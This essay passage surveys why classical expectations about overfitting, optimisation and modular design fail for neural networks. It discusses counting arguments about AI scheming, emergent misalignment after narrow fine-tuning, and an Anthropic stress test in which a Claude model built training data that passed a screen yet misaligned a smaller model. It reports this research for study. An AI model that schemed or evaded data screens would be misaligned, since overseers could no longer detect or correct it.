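Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that calling such networks "simple" hides a gap in the explanation. Classical theory proves that a learner restricted to a small enough class of models will have a small generalisation gap, whatever the data. The newer accounts concern the simplicity of an individual model, which depends on the code used to describe it, so a model that is short in one code could be long in another. The compression bounds are valid theorems about individual models, but they are tight only if the models that fit are short in a code chosen beforehand, which depends on the data. Photographs and text evidently have much structure that networks can exploit, but other data may not. Sterkenburg and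 colleagues cite work in which the usual bias towards simple functions suited images but not tabular data.

This objection doesn't affect Wilson's mathematics, but it weakens his claim that little mystery is left. The old theory can be used to bound the error on new data of a trained network that compresses well, but it did not predict that trained networks would compress well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also identify where the textbook warning went beyond the theory. According to the classical theorem, a learner is guaranteed to do well on every possible kind of data only if its class of models is limited. A learner without that guarantee may still do well on the kinds of data that actually occur. Statisticians who expected large networks to fail had treated the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure.

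### Where the old warning still holds

Noise remains dangerous near the interpolation threshold, as the regression example and the experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues showed. It also makes a perfect training score uninformative for a network of any size. If the labels are so noisy that even the best possible rule would get 10% of them wrong, a network with no training error has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training and test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that more data cannot bring the gap below that.

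Small datasets are a particular problem for fine-tuning. Reducing the number of examples from a million to 1,000 raises the limit for a 10,000-bit model from 5.9 to 186 percentage points. The pretrained network existed before the new examples were collected, so a developer can treat it as given and count only the bits that describe how fine-tuning changes it. Even so, to keep the limit at 5.9 points with 1,000 examples, the developer could choose among only about 50 changes, all specified in advance.

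Repeated data can make a dataset look larger than it is. If a million rows consist of 100,000 examples, each appearing ten times, the dataset has only 100,000 independent examples, and the limit for the same model is then 18.6 points.

Test data similarly become less reliable with repeated use. If 1,000 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best will get about 66 right, but it will still get only about half of any new questions right. Developers face a milder version of this risk when they change the settings and retrain after every disappointing test score. They can avoid it by setting aside another set of examples and using it only at the end.

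These calculations show when a good score stops being reliable evidence, but a network may still do well beyond that point. For example, a fine-tuned model may generalise well from 1,000 examples even though nothing guarantees that it will.

Large language models are a weaker counterexample to the counting rule than their size suggests. Wilson notes that many of them are not overparameterised. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the comparison is rough, but pretraining at this scale does not clearly break the rule. Fine-tuning clearly does, because the same model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples has about four million parameters per example.

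### Counting the networks that would scheme

An argument about AI risk has the same form as the old warning, although there is no evidence that it came from statistics. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether training could produce schemers, models that behave well during training in order to gain power later. He says a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some version of a "counting argument".

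The argument concerns an advanced model that pursues goals and can tell that it is being trained. Many long-term goals would give such a model a reason to scheme, which means scoring well now in order to act on the goal later. A model that scores well without scheming needs a more specific goal. The argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer, because more of the possible goals lead to scheming. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many routes to scheming make it a serious possibility unless something about training rules it out.

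In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning predicts universal overfitting. They consider a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly all other problems, yet the network learned to add.

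Networks can also learn bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids such solutions even though they exist nearby. Belrose and Pope conclude that treating all the possibilities as equally likely is a mistake, and they put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

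A reader of the essay replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings, not functions. Training adjusts parameters, and many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Counting settings would therefore favour generalisation, which agrees with Chiang and colleagues' experiment with randomly drawn parameters. On this view, the addition example refutes only arguments that count functions. But to count the settings that produce schemers, we would need to know which goals a network can represent simply, and we have no theory of that.

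Another reader argued that simplicity might even favour schemers, since "pursue some goal or other" is a shorter specification than "be helpful". Carlsmith doubts this advantage is large. The reader granted that deception takes extra computation, because a schemer must keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

The analogy between scheming and overfitting is also limited. An overfitted network does poorly on new examples of the same kind as its training data, whereas a successful schemer would do well on them and behave differently only in situations the tests did not include. The long record of networks doing well on test data is therefore strong evidence against universal overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming.

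In a video-game experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in a few per cent of the training episodes fixed this. Countless bizarre rules would have fitted either version of the training, and the agent learned none of them, but the simple rule it learned first was not the one its developers wanted.

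*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a classic puzzle to show how much depends on what one counts. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. Knowing only that the chord is random is not enough to answer, because the probability is 1/3 if one chooses two points on the circumference, 1/2 if one chooses a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the chord's midpoint from anywhere in the circle.

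In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that perhaps very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author accepts counting arguments as some evidence, but thinks they become weaker the less the count resembles the way systems are trained. This is more defensible than treating them as no evidence.

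It also leaves the figure of 0.1% without enough support. Refuting an argument for scheming removes one reason to expect it, but a probability that low needs positive evidence that training favours other goals. Belrose and Pope offer only brief suggestions, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that it was no longer being tested, and researchers can experiment on trained models to see how readily networks learn to do that.

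## Optimisation: the expectation that training would get stuck or blow up

Before a network can generalise, gradient descent has to find parameters that fit the data. Someone trained in optimisation had reason to doubt that it would, because it might stop at a poor solution or take steps so large that the loss grew without limit. Researchers published the first worry, but the second is a reconstruction from a textbook rule about step sizes.

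### Convex and non-convex problems

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. A local minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss. In a convex problem, every local minimum is the lowest point anywhere. If a lower point existed, the line from the local minimum to it would slope down, and the graph could not lie above that line, so a small move towards the lower point would lower the loss.

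Neural networks have non-convex losses, even tiny ones. LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, gave the example of a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, which has to map 0.5 to 0.5 and −0.5 to −0.5. Without biases or activation functions, it just multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, and the average squared error is

loss = ¼(1 − uv)²

The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but it is 0.25 halfway between them, at (0, 0). The gradient is zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent would never leave if it started exactly there. But (0, 0) is a saddle point, since the loss falls if u and v move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. Gradient descent escapes slowly if it starts slightly to one side. With a step size of 0.5 and a start at (0.01, 0), u + v grows by about a quarter per step and is still below 1 after 20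 steps.

Plotted over one or two parameters, a non-convex loss looks like a mountain range, and a ball released at a random point rolls into the nearest valley, which is probably not the deepest.

### The turn to convex methods

Support vector machines avoid the problem of poor local minima. In their usual form, they compare a new input with stored training examples and take a weighted sum of the similarities. Training sets only the weights, and the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

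Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, wrote that research had until recently favoured methods with convex losses. In a talk the same year, LeCun said the field had "an acute convexivitis epidemic". Most work on neural networks had used a single hidden layer because deeper networks were hard to train. A common explanation, Bengio and LeCun reported, was that training from a random start often got stuck in poor local minima or on plateaus.

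Both men advocated neural networks and were describing their rivals, so they may have exaggerated. Support vector machines also did well on the benchmarks of the time, so fear of local minima was not the only reason to prefer them. On the MNIST digits, LeCun listed an error of 1.4% for a support vector machine and 1.6% for a network with 800 hidden units. But on harder images, which showed objects against cluttered backgrounds, the support vector machine got 43.3% wrong and a convolutional network 7.8%.

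LeCun also said that large networks gave very consistent results from run to run. They had many local minima, but these were mostly about equally good.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

*On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (2014) points out that saddle points are extremely unlikely in one dimension, whereas minima and maxima always occur. A network's loss surface has one dimension for each parameter, and at a minimum it can't curve downwards in any of them. If each direction at a level point were independently as likely to curve up as down, about one level point in 10³⁰ would be a minimum for a network with 100 parameters.

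Unlike coin tosses, the curvatures of a real loss function in different directions are not independent. Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, relied on a more careful calculation that Bray and Dean had made in statistical physics for random functions of many variables. In these functions, nearly all points with zero gradient and a high loss are saddles, and nearly all minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to training was saddle points, which slow gradient descent, rather than local minima.

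This conclusion was also borrowed from another field, since it concerned random functions and a network's loss is not one. Numerical searches seemed to confirm it, reporting that level points with a higher loss had more downward directions. But Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) tested the search methods in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. The methods worked on a network without activation functions, where algebra gives the right answers. With activation functions, they often stopped at points where the loss still sloped. These points showed much the same relation between loss and downward directions, so the earlier searches are weak evidence about true level points.

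### Straight and bent paths

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a different test that needs no level points. The experimenter trains a network, draws a straight line from its initial parameters to its final ones, and measures the loss along the line. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) reports that the loss typically falls all the way along, although training itself takes a far less direct route. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports the same result in all 60 trials on networks that solve physical equations.

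So the straight line from the starting weights to the solution usually crosses no ridge in the loss. This finding is weaker than it may sound, because the experimenter can draw the line only after training has found its endpoint. Lucas and colleagues also reliably produced exceptions by encouraging the weights to move far from their starting values.

The straight line between solutions from separate training runs does cross a ridge of high loss. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image networks from different random starts. Midway between two solutions on CIFAR-10, the test error of one type of network reached 90%, which is no better than guessing. They then put a single bend in the line and trained its position, repeatedly picking a random point on the path and moving the bend to lower the loss there.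 Training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the bent path, a finding called mode connectivity. Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths at the same time.

The two-weight network shows how extra parameters can open a path between minima. Any route from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) must cross a point where uv = 0 and the loss is 0.25. With a second hidden unit, the network multiplies its input by u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. u₁v₁ can then shrink from 1 to 0 while u₂v₂ grows from 0 to 1. Next, u₁ and v₁ can both become negative, so that u₁v₁ grows back to 1 while u₂v₂ shrinks to 0. The sum stays at 1 throughout, so the loss stays at zero.

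Garipov and colleagues connected solutions that ordinary training had found, but they did not show that every solution is connected. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) gives an example of an overparameterised two-layer network in which some solutions are not connected.

### Bad minima that do exist

*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) proved that every local minimum is a global one, but for networks with activation functions the proof needs a simplifying independence assumption. The claim is false without such an assumption, as *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) showed. Safran and Shamir trained small networks to imitate a target network of the same kind, so a perfect fit always existed. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of sizes and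 used exact computer arithmetic to confirm the bad minima they found.

| Hidden units in the target | Hidden units in the trained network | Runs that ended in a bad minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 34.6% |
| 20 | 20 | 94% |
| 19 | 20 | 49.1% |
| 18 | 20 | None |

Safran and Shamir found that networks with just enough units for the problem got stuck more often as they grew, as people had feared. One spare unit helped a good deal, and with two or more they found no bad minima at any size they tried. The extra parameters that worried statisticians therefore make training easier. LeCun had said in 2007 that gradient descent was unreliable when a network had "just the right size to learn the problem", and had recommended making it much larger than necessary.

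Even the bad minima had fairly low loss. With 20 units in each network, their loss averaged 0.033, whereas always predicting the target's average output would give about 3.4.

### The step-size limit

The other worry comes from a short calculation. Suppose the loss is ax²/2, a valley with curvature a. Its slope at x is ax, so a step of gradient descent moves x to

x − step × ax = (1 − step × a)x

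Every step multiplies x by the same number, and x shrinks only if that number is between −1 and 1, so the step size must be below 2/a. If a is 10, the limit is 0.2. A step size of 0.15 multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps across the valley and lands half as far from the bottom. A step size of 0.21 multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the bottom as at the start.

With many parameters, the most sharply curved direction limits the step size, and researchers call its curvature the sharpness. Standard theory guarantees that the loss falls at every step if the step size is below 2/sharpness. A cautious engineer would stay well below that limit and expect training to blow up above it. The calculation assumes that the curvature is the same everywhere in the valley.

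### Training at the edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracked the sharpness of networks during full-batch training, which uses all the training examples for every step. The sharpness kept rising until it crossed the limit, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01. It then hovered around the limit, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. Training didn't diverge, stall, or jump to a flatter region and stay there, though one might have expected any of these. When the researchers cut the step size, which raises the limit, the sharpness climbed again until it reached the new limit.

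The two-weight network shows why training need not diverge when sharpness exceeds the limit. Where the network fits perfectly, its sharpness is (u² + v²)/2. Near the solution (3, ⅓) this is 4.56, but the limit for a step size of 0.5 is 4. Gradient descent from (3, 0.3) goes as follows.

| Step | u | v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 0.24 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 2.92 | 0.12 | 0.107 |
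| 12 | 2.69 | 0.04 | 0.199 |
| 16 | 2.55 | 0.27 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 2.55 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

At first the error grows as the rule predicts. But each step also multiplies u² − v² by 1 − (1 − uv)²/16, so large errors bring the two weights closer in size, where the valley is flatter. Training settles at a solution with a sharpness of 3.3.

This toy network jumps to a flatter region and stays there. In Cohen and colleagues' networks, by contrast, reducing the loss kept pushing the sharpness back up, so it stayed at the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function for which the sharpness ends just below the limit, and proved why.

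In 2024 Cohen and other colleagues proposed an account called the central flow, which describes the average path and leaves out the bouncing. If the parameters bounce a distance d to either side of a valley floor with sharpness S, their average loss is the loss on the floor plus Sd²/2. Moving downhill on this average reduces the sharpness as well as the loss, and larger bounces reduce the sharpness more strongly. The bounces grow until this effect cancels the rise in sharpness. Regis and Chewi (2026) explain in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* that the result is a smooth descent that never enters regions where the sharpness exceeds 2/step. They extended the account to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that scales the step for each parameter, and it tracked real training runs closely.

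The original derivation of the central flow was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) has since derived it as a formal limit of gradient descent. This derivation explains why the sharpness stops rising but assumes the rise.

### Language models and the limits of the rule

Large networks train on a small random batch of examples at each step, and the sharpness of the full loss then often stays below 2 divided by the step size. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the curvature of each batch's own loss, measured in the direction of that batch's gradient, reaches this limit instead.

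Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of language models with up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated training on it with various step sizes. At many checkpoints the simulated training blew up at about the step size in use, while the real training continued normally. Training moved away from this edge of stability when batches were small or the step size had dropped far enough.

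They also found that the loss curved slightly downward in some directions throughout pretraining. A local minimum has no such directions, so these models were not stuck in one.

The evidence for larger models is less direct. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, estimated sharpness from the smallest step that would raise the loss. Sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, fell early in training and then rose for the rest of it, as one would expect with a step size that kept shrinking.

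The classical stability analysis still holds locally. It correctly gives the level at which sharpness stops rising in full-batch training, although it was meant to mark where training fails. It is less useful as a limit on the step size. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work in which steps of up to 40/sharpness, twenty times that limit, still lowered the loss early in training.

Steps that are far too large still harm training. When Cai and colleagues raised the peak step size until it averaged about ten times their estimated limit, the models finished with a higher loss. In the two-weight network, from the same start at (3, 0.3), a step size of 2 raises the loss from 0.0025 to more than 2,800 in three steps.

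## Engineering: the expectation that a network divides into separate parts

Someone has to maintain a trained network, and software engineers have firm ideas about what makes a system maintainable. They build large programs from modules, each of which does one job and exchanges data with the rest of the program through a narrow interface, a short list of what may go in and come out. In an accounting program, an engineer can rewrite the module that calculates sales tax without changing the one that prints invoices. If the tax comes out wrong, the engineer knows to look in the sales tax module.

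In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned engineers not to expect machine learning systems to divide into separate parts. They agreed that modular design makes isolated changes easy, but their experience at Google was that its boundaries are hard to enforce when a system's behaviour depends on data, a problem they summarised as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

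Suppose that a model predicts a building's heating bill from two thermometers on the same roof, and that training gives each a weight of one half. If someone removes one thermometer and retrains the model, the weight on the other doubles. If a thermometer has always read two degrees too high, training has compensated for the error, so correcting the thermometer without retraining the model makes the predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues were writing about the inputs and settings of whole systems, but much the same applies to a unit inside a network, because its inputs are the outputs of other units and training adjusts them all together.

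The expectation of separate parts shows up in how people think about changing trained networks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the hope of finding the circuits (groups of connected units that perform a task) responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesigning them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task changes how it does that task and little else.

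Nothing built into training makes either of these true. Programmers divide up their code because they have limited memories, work in teams and must fix one another's mistakes, and the loss measures none of this. Gradient descent changes every parameter that affects the error. In the XOR network, the first step corrected for one wrong answer by changing all nine parameters, which also changed the three right answers. Parts with separate jobs will form only where that happens to lower the loss.

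### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious candidate for a part is the single unit, often called a neuron. In an ideal image network, each neuron would respond to one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons come close to this, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image network InceptionV1. Many others respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models.

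A neuron can also seem to respond to one kind of input when it responds to several. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott describe a case from 2021. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern. When they used sentences from a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to another kind of sentence.

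Elhage and colleagues explain such neurons by superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces a list of 1,000 numbers, which is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. The layer can store more than 1,000 features because, although only 1,000 directions can all be at right angles to one another, far more can be nearly at right angles.

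Two random directions in a space with 1,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles. If each direction is a list of 1,000 numbers with length 1, their overlap is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The overlap is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, so a typical number is about 0.032 in size, and a typical product is about 0.001 in size. Positive and negative products are equally likely and largely cancel, so the sum of 1,000 of them is typically about √1,000 × 0.001, or 0.03.

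Suppose the layer holds 10,000 features in random directions, each with a strength of 1 when active, and the next layer treats a feature as present when the overlap between its direction and the layer's activity exceeds 0.5. Each active feature adds a little interference to the reading of all the others.

| Features active at once | Typical interference | Features wrongly read as present |
|---|---|---|
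| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 560 |

With ten active features, a false reading occurs about once in 350 inputs. With 100, the readings are useless. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Sparse features are plausible for real data, since most sentences are not in French and most patches of a photograph contain no snout. But superposition also means that each neuron takes part in thousands of features, so adjusting it for one feature disturbs the others.

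### Two features on one neuron

The calculation shows that a layer could store features in this way. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such an arrangement, using toy networks that had to compress a list of artificial features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list.

The smallest case has two features and one neuron. The neuron can hold the first feature minus the second. A positive value goes to the first output, and a negative value goes to the second with its sign flipped. The other output is 0. This works when only one feature is active. If only the first is active, at 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, and if only the second is active, at 0.6, they are 0 and 0.6. If both are active at those values, the neuron holds 0.2, so the outputs are 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

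The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the average value for the second. The better choice depends on how often the features occur. The table gives the total squared error when both features are equally important and an active feature takes any value between 0 and 1.

| Chance that each feature is active | Error if the neuron stores one feature | Error if it stores both |
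|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Having two features share a neuron reduces the error when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time. When each is active 10% of the time, sharing cuts the error by a factor of nine, so gradient descent strongly favors a neuron with two unrelated meanings.

Trained networks with five features of unequal importance and a two-dimensional layer followed the same logic. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20 behaved similarly. Networks without an activation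 function never stored more features than they had dimensions, because they could not filter out the interference.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. They knew what to look for because they built the features themselves, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model or even an agreed definition of a feature.

### Deleting and swapping layers

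If neurons are too small to be modules, layers might still be modules. Researchers in computer vision had long pictured a network as a pipeline in which early layers find edges, later ones find shapes and the last ones recognise objects. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote that they expected deleting a layer after training to break a network, just as skipping a station on an assembly line ruins every later step.

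Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer network of an older design called VGG reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. But deleting one block from a residual network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, hardly changed its accuracy, apart from a modest loss at the few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting more blocks or shuffling their order raised the error gradually, and it was still only around 20% with ten blocks gone.

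In VGG, each layer replaces the output of the one before, whereas a block in a residual network adds its result to its input and passes on the sum. Deleting a block therefore removes one contribution from a running total. Veit and colleagues describe the residual network as a collection of routes, since information can pass through each block or skip it. A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ routes, and removing one block leaves half of them intact.

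Transformers have the same kind of running total. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when researchers deleted layers one at a time, only the first was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, though losing the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of the layers' operations can happen in either order.

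Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found that on some kinds of problem a model can skip its middle layers, run them out of order or run them in parallel. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that running a block of four middle layers a second time, with no further training, improved results on some simple reasoning tasks.

The layers of a language model do different jobs, but they don't form a strict pipeline. Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, the next build up features, later ones turn these into predictions, and the last sharpen those predictions.

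Much of the evidence for robustness also comes from easy tests. Most next-token predictions need little reasoning, and a multiple-choice test gives some marks for guessing. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on harder tasks. News summaries mostly stayed good, but removing certain layers made scores for school mathematics and programming collapse. Some models could no longer reliably give the first token of the answer to a sum such as (7 + 5) − 6. Deleting layer 23 of a Qwen model made unbalanced brackets much more common in the code it wrote.

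Removing several layers from a Llama model reduced the share of mathematics problems it solved from 79.3% to 0.9%. Shrestha and colleagues then fine-tuned all the remaining parameters on the intact model's own solutions to similar problems, which raised the share to only 51.5%. Arithmetic evidently depends on particular layers, even though removing them barely changes average performance on ordinary text.

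### Fine-tuning that spreads

Few engineers would try deleting a layer from a product's model, but developers fine-tune models all the time, and this can have effects far outside the task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it proposed violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

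Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure answers to the programming requests and, as a control, separately on correct answers to the same requests, then asked each model 44 unrelated questions. Only the model trained on insecure answers became broadly misaligned, so neither fine-tuning itself nor the subject of programming was responsible. Bad advice on health, law or car maintenance had a stronger effect than insecure code. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice included robbing a bank among its suggestions.

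Safety training did not explain the effect. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any fine-tuning, all in a few narrow areas. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary version. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for its own bad answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model.

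They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity with a few active features out of many. Of 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen most after training on bad advice. One, which they labelled a "toxic persona", affected misalignment more than any other. Adding its direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. If insecure code and criminal advice both depend on this direction, training that strengthens it for one will also strengthen it for the other.

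### How far the effects reach

Later work disputes that one shared direction explains every case. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted a "misalignment direction" from each of several models fine-tuned on different data. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average overlap of 0.77, but the overlap between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, close to what unrelated directions would give. The form of the data also mattered, since misalignment fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues presented the same material as code instead of advice.

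They propose that the effect spreads according to similarity. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training data. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to the centre tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. The −0.73 figure is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide scatter, so predictions for individual prompts are less reliable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how well aligned its answer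 will be afterwards.

This partly supports the engineer's expectation. A change does stay more or less local, but it mainly affects questions with similar internal representations in the network, and a person might sort those questions into different subjects.

The size of the effect is harder to measure. Domingues and colleagues point out that most studies use from a few to about fifty questions, and that the measured rate depends on the judge (usually another language model) and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately on 3,202 test items. They excluded items from the same domain as the training data and checked that the models had not simply become incompetent. The effect remained, while control models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost none. Models with nearly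 the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong, but each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Reversing the damage may also be less simple than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly rapid recovery in its own experiments, but that recovery depended largely on the good and bad examples having responses of different lengths.

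Software teams normally review a change before accepting it, and the equivalent for fine-tuning is to screen the training data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which a Claude model wrote data that passed such a screen and still misaligned a small research model. The Claude model could test its data against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with any single example therefore can't be sure how training on the whole set will change a model.

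### Training a network to have parts

If networks are tangled because training does not penalise tangles, adding a penalty or a constraint should make them less tangled. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using the sparse language models from OpenAI's ablation experiments, which they had trained on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections through which to mix signals.

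For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same loss on its training text. The circuit for matching quotation marks had 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and a later layer copied the result to the end of the string. Including connections to the rest of the model, the components had only 41. This is about as close to a narrow interface as anyone has found in a language model.

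*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers each have an explanation that a person can check. This is not true of dense models.

For a fixed total number of parameters, sparser models were worse at predicting text. Making the models wider eased this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely to match the most capable models. Engineers accept some inefficiency in ordinary software to keep it modular, but rarely this much.

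Researchers are therefore also trying to find parts in existing dense networks. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with mappings between their internal activations, and report preliminary success. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split a trained network's weights into simpler pieces. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is an example of this approach.

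### The dispute over taking networks apart

Researchers openly disagree about whether this effort is worthwhile. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks down to their neurons and circuits. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott replied a month later that the whole programme is based on the mistaken idea that neural networks work like clockwork.

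Hendrycks and Hiscott compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict molecule by molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a description that short captured the model's behaviour, they argue, a far smaller model would have been enough. A short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

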